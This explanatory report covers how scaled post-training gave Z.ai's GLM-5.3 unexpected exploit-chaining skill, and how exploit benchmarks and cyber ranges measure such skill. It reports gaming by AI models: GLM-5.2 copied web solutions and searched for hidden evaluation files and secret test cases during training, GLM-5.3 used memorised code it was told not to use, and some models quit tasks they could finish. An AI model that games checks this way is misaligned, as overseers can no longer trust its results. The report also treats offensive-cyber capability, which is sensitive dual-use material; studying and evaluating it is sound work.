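# Unplanned offensive-cyber capabilities from scaled post-training, and how AI developers have reported and handled them

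## Post-training, long-horizon environments and exploit chains

On 14 August 2026, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a language model built for programming. Z.ai reported that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had grown faster in training than the company expected. It held back the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

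GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. The new skill therefore did not come from a bigger model or more pre-training. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, had already seen a similar progression in closed-weight models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

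### From base model to agent

Developers train a language model in two phases, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. This phase takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. The base model for GLM-5, which opened the current series in February 2026, was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), according to the GLM-5 Team's technical report *GLM-5* (2026). About 160 billion distinct tokens came from pairs of problem reports and code changes in software projects. A base model of this sort has therefore been trained on a great deal of faulty code before post-training begins.

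Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training rewards what works. The boundary between pre-training and post-training is not sharp. GLM-5's base model, for example, had already been trained on synthetic records of agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

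In rough outline, one step of reinforcement learning on a programming task starts with the model in an environment, such as a working copy of a software project with a bug report, a command line and an automatic checker. The model takes an action, such as opening a file or running the program, reads the output, and takes another action. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Z.ai used to train GLM-5.2, and represents such an attempt as a sequence of actions and observations, a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁ and so on. When the model stops, the checker tests the result and returns a reward R, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

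The training then has to establish whether that reward was better or worse than usual. In a common method the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

The GLM-5 Team used groups of 32 attempts at each problem when training the model to reason. If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the choices in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, and it limits how much one update can change them. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, no attempt scores above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. That is a good reason to choose hard but solvable problems, and the team looked for ones that its previous model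 rarely or never solved but stronger models could.

In this simple form, the reward depends only on the outcome, so training strengthens whatever helped, such as reading unfamiliar code patiently, guessing at a cause and testing the guess, or giving up on a dead end. These habits are not specific to programming. Training also strengthens cheating, which is not specific to programming either, if it gets past the checker. Irregular's researchers warned of this after GLM-5.3, in their tests, reached correct answers by reproducing memorised code that they had told it not to use.

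Stretching a task from minutes to hours breaks parts of this procedure. Attempts at long tasks differ widely in length, so if a system waits for a whole batch, the fast attempts sit unused until the slowest have finished. *Li²SAO* (2026) starts from this problem. Developers now often run attempts and training side by side ("asynchronous" training), using each attempt as soon as it ends. But by then the model may have changed several times, so the record shows the behaviour of older versions. Hou and colleagues deal with this token by token. They divide the probability that the current model gives to a recorded token by the probability that the model gave it during the attempt. In their coding runs, they ignored any token whose ratio fell outside the range 0.2 to 4.

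Assigning credit is harder still. After hundreds of turns, a single pass or fail gives little idea which turn mattered. Hou and colleagues train a second network, the value model, to estimate at each point how well the attempt will end. In simplified form, the credit for an action starts from

δ = r + γV(start of the next action) − V(end of this action)

where r is any reward received at that point, V is the value model's estimate and γ is a discount on later rewards. A command whose output reveals the cause of a bug raises the estimate, and so earns credit long before the final check. With this machinery the model can learn from one attempt per task instead of a group. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method lifted the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 23.0% to 29.8%, while the group method with the same filtering of old tokens reached 27.0%. The gain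 is modest, the model is small, and the experiment did not touch cyberattacks. It does make credible that developers can train on attempts of this length without the process falling apart: an unmodified group method collapsed after about 160 steps of the authors' training.

Once a developer can train on long attempts, the main constraint is the supply of good tasks, and "environment scaling" means enlarging that supply. The GLM-5 team assembled more than 10,000 environments from real software engineering, along with command-line tasks and difficult searches. Z.ai's launch post for GLM-5.3, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, reported "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". Constellation Research quotes another line, in which Z.ai describes tasks that look less like exercises and "more like real units of expert work".

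With more tasks, a model gains less from memorising particular answers. Training on more kinds of work rewards habits that carry over from one kind to another. More compute allows more attempts, which matters most for the hardest tasks, because a model has to succeed at least once before training can make success more likely. Z.ai also deliberately included vulnerability-finding tasks in the training mixture, the Spanish technology site Xataka reported on launch day.

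### From a crash to an exploit chain

An attack on software often starts from a mistake in the code, and the first sign of the mistake may be that the program crashes on an unusual input. Many crashes are only a nuisance. A crash becomes a proven vulnerability when someone can trigger the fault at will and show that an attacker could use it. This demonstration is called a proof of concept, and it need not give anyone control of the system. An exploit uses the flaw to gain access that the attacker should not have, and the amount of access varies. ExploitBench, a test that Xataka describes, measures how far a model gets, from triggering a fault, to reading and altering data it should not be able to reach, to running code of its choice.

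An exploit chain combines several such steps. For example, a firm might keep its records on an internal machine. Flaw A, in a public-facing program, lets an outsider act as an ordinary user of the machine that runs it. Flaw B lets an ordinary user of that machine become its administrator. The administrator can reach the internal machine, where flaw C gives access to the records. A reviewer who saw only flaw B might rate it minor because an attacker needs access to the first machine to use it, but flaw A gives outsiders that access and so makes flaw B serious.

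Skill at the early stages does not guarantee skill at the later ones. Z.ai's own figures, which had not been independently confirmed at the time, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, a restricted model from the American developer Anthropic, at reproducing known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%), but well behind it at developing exploits (54.4% against 78%).

The later stages partly require ordinary software engineering. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding and exploiting flaws resembles software development, and that the danger comes mainly from general reasoning and code-writing, and less from memorised exploits. It also rates chaining as much harder than scouting a target. This is a position paper, so its claims are informed argument rather than measurement, but Irregular's tests in simulated networks fit them.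 A model had to select attack paths, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failed approaches. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once.

Exploit chains are hard partly because every step must succeed. If a chain has ten steps and each has a 90% chance, the whole chain succeeds about 35% of the time. If the model notices each failure and retries that step once at the same odds, the figure rises to about 90%. Real steps are not independent, but a model that checks its own progress and changes course can still get much further than one that merely knows more about code. The model also has to remember earlier steps, because a detail from the second may only become useful in the ninth, and a model that has lost it by then must start again or fail. The GLM-5 Team gave its model a mode that keeps earlier reasoning available across turns. The team meant this for long coding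 jobs, but it could also help with exploit chains, which are long too.

Defenders want the same abilities. A maintainer with many crash reports has to know which crashes an attacker could turn into something worse, and the surest way to find out is to try. In the example above, someone who can build the chain learns that repairing A or B would break it. Zhuo and colleagues' central argument is that tools that only detect flaws are poor at predicting how an attack would proceed, so defenders should develop attacking agents and confine them to audited cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for safe practice. Some practical evidence supports this. Z.ai says that its models, working with Chinese security teams, have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects after expert review. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts many public AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after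 American models refused its requests.

However, a shared skill may not help attackers and defenders equally. Zhuo and colleagues concede that attackers can fail thousands of times and still profit from a few successes, and they cite work suggesting that attackers will gain more. A defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it and get the fix to everyone who runs the software.

Who can use a model's offensive-cyber skill depends largely on whether its weights are open or closed. With closed weights, the developer runs the model on its own machines, so it can monitor customers' requests, refuse some, close accounts and improve its safeguards later. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have largely kept their most powerful models closed. With open weights, anyone can download the model, modify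 it and run it independently. Z.ai checks requests and monitors the model's reasoning on its own platform, but these controls do not apply to downloaded copies, and the company acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people used or changed the model afterwards.

### Three senses of "emergent"

Z.ai's launch post presented GLM-5.3 as a model for "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", as quoted in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. "Emergent" can mean at least three things here, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

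A capability is unplanned if the developer did not aim for it, or did not expect it at that strength. Z.ai seems to mean the second, since it explains in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The claim therefore depends on the company's forecast as well as on the model, and a company that never made a careful forecast is easily surprised. Outsiders can check such a claim only if the developer recorded its expectations beforehand.

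A capability emerges abruptly if its measured level jumps where one would expect a steady rise. Showing this requires measurements at many points in training or across many model sizes, and even then the jump may come from how the test is scored. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, but results from two finished models can't show whether the improvement was gradual or abrupt.

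The word can also mean that the capability transferred from training on something else. The work of Zhuo and colleagues gives reason to expect this in a model that gets better at software engineering. To establish that transfer occurred, a researcher has to know what the training tasks contained, and would ideally train a second model without the security tasks.

A capability can be unplanned, transferred or abrupt without being all three. Suppose a developer trains a model only on ordinary programming, and its exploit-building score rises by two points every week when staff had predicted half a point. The capability is unplanned and transferred, but not abrupt. If another developer deliberately trains on exploit-building, sees no success for a month, and then sees the rate leap about when its engineers had predicted, the capability is only abrupt. A company might also teach its model programming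 because it wants a security tool and believes that programming skill improves exploit-building. If the scores then climb smoothly and on schedule, the capability is only transferred. If a developer trains on exploits directly, expects little, and gets a large and steady improvement, the capability is neither transferred nor abrupt, and only the developer's forecast was wrong.

GLM-5.3 does not match any of these closely. Z.ai deliberately added vulnerability-finding tasks, so it planned for some progress in security, but the skill developed surprisingly far as training continued. The model's ability to carry out the later stages of exploitation may have come from those tasks, the general coding work, or both, and calling it emergent does not settle which.

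## How vulnerability discovery and exploit chaining are measured

Most public figures on models' offensive cyber skills in 2026 come from a few tests, which cover different stages of turning a flaw into a finished attack. CyberGym covers the first stage, ExploitBench and ExploitGym cover building an exploit, and cyber ranges cover moving through a whole network.

### Reproducing a known flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records the crashes. In the main version of the test, the model gets the unrepaired source code and a short description of the flaw, such as its rough location, type and cause. It has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The checker runs this input on the program from before and after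 the repair, using a sanitizer, a tool that detects illegal use of memory. The model succeeds if the sanitizer stops the old version but not the repaired one. A crash from an unrelated bug usually appears in both versions and so does not count.

The CyberGym paper cites an earlier study in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 22.0% of CyberGym's tasks with extended reasoning and 7.7% without it. A year later, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3.

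Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, presents that score as a result in vulnerability discovery, but the main version of CyberGym tests something easier, because it gives the model a description of a known flaw. A separate level tests discovery by giving the model only the code. Two other levels give more help than the main version, first a crash trace and then the patch. A CyberGym score means little unless the level is reported, because results vary widely between levels. The company noze, in an article also called *GLM-5.3*, quotes the CyberGym paper's results for an older model, GPT-4.1, which solved 3.45% of tasks with the code alone, 9.36% with a description, 13.07% with the crash trace and 17.12% with the patch.

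The test also ends once the agent causes a crash, and it covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), has 920 flaws from 139 projects and requires the agent to find the flaw, prove it and repair it. It still does not require a working exploit.

### From a flaw to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) begins at the stage where CyberGym ends. Its 41 tasks use known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and several other browsers. The model gets the source code, a description of the bug, and the fix, but no input that triggers the bug. An attacker who studies a published fix before users have installed it is in the same position. Chrome's usual protections stay on, and the model has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call.

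The score records how far the model gets, using 16 yes-or-no flags in five tiers. Two flags are for reaching the faulty code and three are for triggering the bug. Four are for controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain the damage, and five are for reaching memory outside it. The last two are for taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice. An ordinary program grades the model by setting new random challenges that it can meet only if it has the ability being tested, so merely claiming success does not raise its score.

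ExploitBench's ladder shows how far each model gets. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic did not release to the public, triggered 37 of the 41 bugs, gained control inside the sandbox on 35, got outside it on 21 and ran its own code on 18. The corresponding numbers for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were 27, 13, 2 and 0. A test that counted only crashes would have put the two models fairly close together. But ExploitBench covers a single program, and models don't have to find the bugs themselves.

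*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 898 instances: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw but, by default, does not get the fix. It has to turn the crash into unauthorised code execution and prove it by fetching a secret string that it could not otherwise read. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw or an easier one nearby. An attempt counts as a success only if it passes both checks.

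The researchers gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard protections switched off. They then turned the protections on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Captured the secret string | Also used the assigned flaw | Still worked with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
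| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, about 17% of the benchmark, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, about 13%. GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other pairing of model and agent software solved more than 15. On kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 22 to 12. The maximum achievable score is unknown, because the benchmark does not have a reference exploit for every flaw and some flaws may not be exploitable at all. All the paper's runs together, including some longer ones, solved 239 tasks.

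Two smaller differences in testing make Mythos Preview's lead less certain. It worked from adjusted instructions, and only one judge, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored its attempts, whereas most other models had two. When human experts checked 58 attempts, the Claude judge agreed with them on 56. In the other two, it wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated bug. Mythos Preview's score of 157 may therefore be slightly too high, but this is very unlikely to account for its lead of 37.

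### Attacks on whole networks

These tests don't require a model to look for a target or decide where to go next, but cyber ranges do. Ghanem, who works on cyber ranges at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute had moved away from public capture-the-flag puzzles, small exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared system, because they were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models.

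AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network where the attacker tries to take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and a run may use up to 100 million tokens. The other range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI counts how many steps each attempt completes and how many attempts reach the end.

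The two counts can give quite different impressions. Before Mythos Preview, the best single run on The Last Ones finished 22 of the 32 steps. Those steps were 69% of the total, but AISI estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 of the attack's 14 hours to complete them. The later steps take much longer than the early ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and that its average was also 22 steps.

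AISI does not publish its ranges. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open alternative with two parts. One has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which the model must find and exploit from outside, without the source code. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the model must extend an initial foothold. Some of these networks contain defensive software or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, completing 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints about where and what the flaws were, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%. This suggests that a good part of the difficulty lay in finding the flaws, a step that ExploitBench and ExploitGym leave out.

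Another limitation of The Last Ones is that its designers planted a route to the goal. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence authority, reviewed the design without finding a complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The range simulates the network of a fictional research company and has stronger security controls, including encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model is told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

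OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs in November 2026, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

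A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could get into one. AISI plans to correct the error and test both levels of initial access separately.

### One benchmark, several headlines

Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. This figure is an average of partial credit, not the share of exploits completed. For each task, the scorer divides the number of flags reached by 16, and a model that runs its own code gets all 16. Models that pose very different risks of attack can therefore get similar scores. A model that collected all nine flags in the three lower tiers on every task but never got out of the sandbox would score 56%. Another model could get about the same score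 by completing roughly 20 of the 41 exploits and only reaching the faulty code in the rest.

ExploitBench also gives each model three attempts at a task and counts every flag it reaches in any of them. If a model has a 30% chance of reaching a flag in one run, it has about a 66% chance of reaching it at least once in three. Lee and Brumley chose this rule to measure what a model can do at its best, which may also matter to an attacker who can try again. Z.ai followed the rule for ExploitBench but reported single-run results for CyberGym and ExploitGym, so the scores in its table measure different things.

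Z.ai ran 869 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, with budgets of two and six hours. It did not time how long each model took to generate text, but calculated this from a standard speed for each model. The speed was 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could therefore generate at most about 828,000 tokens, while Kimi K3 could generate only 288,000 and would need almost six hours to match it. This is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker could do in a few hours, but it does not show which model achieves more with the same amount of generated text.

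Lee and Brumley avoid the problem by limiting turns instead of hours. They point out that in the ExploitGym paper's two-hour runs, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. Limiting turns also favours some models, because some write more in each turn, but the differences are smaller.

Scores also depend on the software that runs the model. When Lee and Brumley's program prompted models to submit partial work and keep going, the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. A developer who changes both the model and the software at once cannot tell from the score which of them improved.

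### How a developer could notice a jump

The most direct method is to test the model during training. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. By running the same tests on each checkpoint, with the same software and budget, they can see whether a skill is improving steadily or has jumped suddenly. They also need to record partial progress, because the number of completed attacks can rise sharply even when the underlying improvement is gradual. In a ten-step chain, for example, an increase in the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole chain from about 11% to 60%.

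Developers have published few comparisons of checkpoints, and Z.ai's model card gives scores only for finished models. The clearest comparison comes from an outside tester, AISI. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and that the later version finished the attack in six of ten attempts, while the earlier one finished it in three of ten. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The later version also finished Cooling Tower three times, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is more likely.

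AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time departure from the trend or the start of a new one, and two models are too few to settle the question.

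Private challenges are better documented. The testing company Irregular keeps a set of expert-made tasks secret so that no model can have seen the answers. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on the hardest group until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. A rise like this can serve as an early warning, but the scores come from different models with changing software around them, so they do not show a jump during the training of any single model. OpenAI says it assessed GPT-6 Astra with public and private automated tests and with expert-led assessments.

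The expert-led work matters because automated tests can only contain known flaws. To find unknown ones, the model has to search real software, and people then have to check its findings, which is laborious. When the CyberGym researchers let agents search widely, one batch of 759 crashes yielded nine confirmed new flaws, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Outside experts also do this sort of work. XBOW, an offensive-security company, had ten people examine Mythos Preview. A developer could hardly repeat this work for every checkpoint, so it makes more sense as a follow-up when automated tests show something unusual.

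Developers can also let testers use a version of the model without its safeguards. The ExploitGym researchers had such access through OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes for vetted users, and AISI tested the Astra models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off. These arrangements are well documented only for finished or nearly finished models.

Outside testing in general also comes far too late to warn anyone during training, though it may still affect the release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. OpenAI's own testing gave earlier notice. In August 2026, while still evaluating the unreleased model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk.

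### How the scores mislead

Several common problems make a model look weaker than it is, and a few make it look stronger.

Once models get nearly everything right on a test, developers can no longer use it to tell a slightly better model from a far better one. When Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, no publicly available model could exploit any of the bugs in the main test to run its own code. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to news reports such as Mathrubhumi's. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also succeed almost every time on the longest of AISI's narrower tasks.

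Public tests may also leak into training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. The maintainers of Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, have lowered some older results for this reason. The best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. CyberGym checked for leakage by adding 139 more recent flaws and found no strong effect, but it tested 2025 models, and its tasks have been public since then. ExploitGym's judge rejects attempts that reproduce a known public exploit. For its CyberGym runs, Z.ai blocked most internet access and removed the projects' version history, which stops a model from looking up an answer but not from remembering one.

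Refusals cause the opposite error by making a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.5 produced 120 working exploits in ExploitGym without OpenAI's safety filters and none with them. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. A company that tested only the public version could wrongly conclude that the model was unable to write exploits. Turning the filters off does not fully solve this, because a model may also have learned to refuse during training. GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

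Models sometimes give up on a task, which is harder to notice than a refusal. In Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym runs, Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6 and cost much less to run, because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) examined the same behavior in two open-weight models on ExploitBench. More than 90% of runs ended because the model stopped while it still had turns left. On the easier half of the tasks, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 32.4% when the researchers let it stop and 67.0% when they kept it working and managed its notes better. In 11% to 14% of the cases where a model declared a step impossible, it later achieved that step in the same run.

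That result matters for claims of sudden progress, because a model's score can jump when a new round of training mainly makes it more persistent, even though the older version could have done much of the same work. The jump in measured skill would be real, but the developer would have overestimated how safe the older model was.

Tests with small budgets also understate a model's skill. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. AISI limits its narrower tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Under the smaller limit, the typical run would have failed long before the model reached the goal. AISI has also found that larger budgets keep improving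 results on its ranges. But a budget can also be unrealistically large. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, which many attackers could afford, while ExploitBench attempts by Mythos Preview cost about $204 each, and covering the whole test would take many attempts.

Shared or badly reset test systems can inflate a score. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, saw one agent use progress that another agent had left on the target, which saved time and money. An attacker might well do the same, but in a test it credits the second agent with the first agent's work.

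The largest difference between all these tests and a real attack is that the tests have no human defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Zero Energy adds automated protection but has no security team to investigate an alarm. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said its results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

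The limited evidence suggests that stealth may lag behind other skills. In AgentCyberRange, models set off honeypots and left warning signs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved all of the company's individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, but only 52% of those in evading detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85% and 51%, respectively. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledge that these cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. In May 2026, AISI said it was building harder evaluations with active defences.

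## GLM-5.3: how exploit chaining appeared in training

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It kept the same base model, which has about 743 billion parameters according to co-founder Tang Jie, quoted by KrASIA, and changed only the post-training. Z.ai had expanded its training environments, tasks and computing over the previous month, according to its launch post, as relayed in GMI Cloud's *GLM-5.3 ships as the strongest coding model among open-weight labs*. It also added material on finding software flaws, which makes the unexpected exploit chaining that followed harder to interpret.

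Z.ai doesn't state in its documentation or model card how many environments or how much compute it used that month, or what share of the tasks concerned security. It is also unclear whether Z.ai continued training the finished GLM-5.2 or repeated the post-training from the base model with a richer mixture.

GLM-5.2 was already a capable security model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep, it performed about as well as leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Building exploits is a separate skill, and Opus 4.6 had solved only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in the original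 tests.

### How Z.ai made the training tasks

Z.ai's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, gives the fullest account of the recipe. Some of the new tasks would take an experienced engineer several days. In one, the model gets the working environment of an engineer who maintains AI training systems, including computing clusters, internal documents, code and past experimental results. It has to find what slows training down, write and test improvements, and deliver a measurable speed-up without breaking anything.

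Writing enough tasks like this by hand would take too long, so Z.ai automated much of the work. AI agents collect patterns from real jobs and turn them into runnable environments, where later steps depend on earlier ones and some facts stay hidden until the model looks for them. Another agent attempts each task to confirm that it can be solved. A process without access to the reference solution produces the automatic checker, presumably so that the checker accepts more than one particular answer.

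The checker must then pass three tests, which Z.ai names but does not explain. Presumably, it must accept a correct solution, reject an attempt that does nothing, and reject an environment in which the problem remains. Z.ai considers the pass-or-fail results from a checker that meets these requirements reliable enough to train on. People still do a meaningful part of the work.

Z.ai also searches the records of attempts for shortcuts that earn a reward without solving the task. GLM-5.2 had taken such shortcuts during training more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. It copied solutions from the web, searched the file system for hidden evaluation files, and combined commands to find and use secret test cases. Z.ai responded with a filter that flags suspicious actions and a language model that judges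 their intent. The system blocks the offending command, returns a dummy response and lets the attempt continue.

This cheating looks a little like an intrusion, because the model went after something its trainers meant to withhold, found a way to it, and used it in the next step. Such episodes show that a coding environment can give a model an incentive to plan around obstacles even when the task has nothing to do with security. Nobody has shown that they contributed to GLM-5.3's hacking skill, and Z.ai tried to stop training from rewarding them. The legitimate tasks also had hidden facts and steps that depended on earlier ones, as exploit chains do.

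### What SAO, slime and IndexShare contributed

Z.ai had three main training and efficiency tools in place by GLM-5.2, so these tools alone can't explain why GLM-5.3 was much better. They did make the extra training on long tasks practical.

Z.ai developed slime, its asynchronous training software, to raise the throughput of reinforcement learning, according to the company's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. Slime affects how many attempts a model can make on Z.ai's chips in a month, but does not determine what the model learns from each one.

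SAO (Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization), the method for learning from a single attempt per task, depends on good estimates from the value model, because poor ones would give credit to the wrong actions. Hou and colleagues first train the value model on a large amount of data, then update it twice for every update of the main model. They also freeze its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, because these layers made its training unstable.

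The full method scored 74.8% on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. The score fell to 69.8% with one update of the value model instead of two, and to 55.3% with a running average of recent rewards in place of the value model. When the full method and the older group method used the same filtering of outdated tokens, they performed about equally for the first 400 training steps, after which the full method did better.

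That fits Z.ai's account of gains that continued as training grew, but Hou and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, coding and writing, not security. Outsiders also can't reproduce it exactly, because the pre-trained value model is not public. *Li²SAO* describes a lighter version without that model, which did better than the group method on tasks with many turns and worse on single-turn reasoning. The many-turn result is the relevant one for exploit chains, and it gives SAO some outside support.

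Z.ai used SAO "with compaction" for GLM-5.3. With compaction, the model writes a summary when the record of an attempt grows too long, then continues from the summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) probably describes the technique Z.ai means, since it covers training an older Z.ai model, GLM-4.5-Air, to write better summaries as part of reinforcement learning. After this training, GLM-4.5-Air needed fewer summaries and fewer tool calls, apparently because it kept the useful details and did not have to repeat earlier exploration.

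IndexShare reduces the computation needed for long contexts. In ordinary attention, a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with L², where L is the length of the text. Sparse attention compares each token with only the k most relevant earlier tokens, which reduces the main part of the computation to about L × k. A small component called an indexer chooses those k tokens, and normally every layer has its own indexer.

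*IndexCache* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, describes how some layers can reuse the indexer's choices from other layers. On GLM-5, removing half of the indexer's computations made the model about 1.2 times as fast, with comparable results. IndexShare, which seems to build on this idea, has four layers share one indexer. According to Z.ai's repository, this reduces the computing per token by a factor of 2.9 at a length of a million tokens. The model can therefore keep a long attack attempt in context with less computing. Z.ai does not report how long its security attempts were, so how much this matters for exploit chaining is a guess.

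### What Z.ai expected

Z.ai deliberately included data and environments for vulnerability discovery in GLM-5.3's training mixture. According to its documentation, the company expected the model to get better at finding and reasoning about flaws, but was surprised by how quickly the ability "continued to develop as training scaled". GLM-5.3 went beyond finding isolated flaws and began forming "coherent plans for complete exploitation chains".

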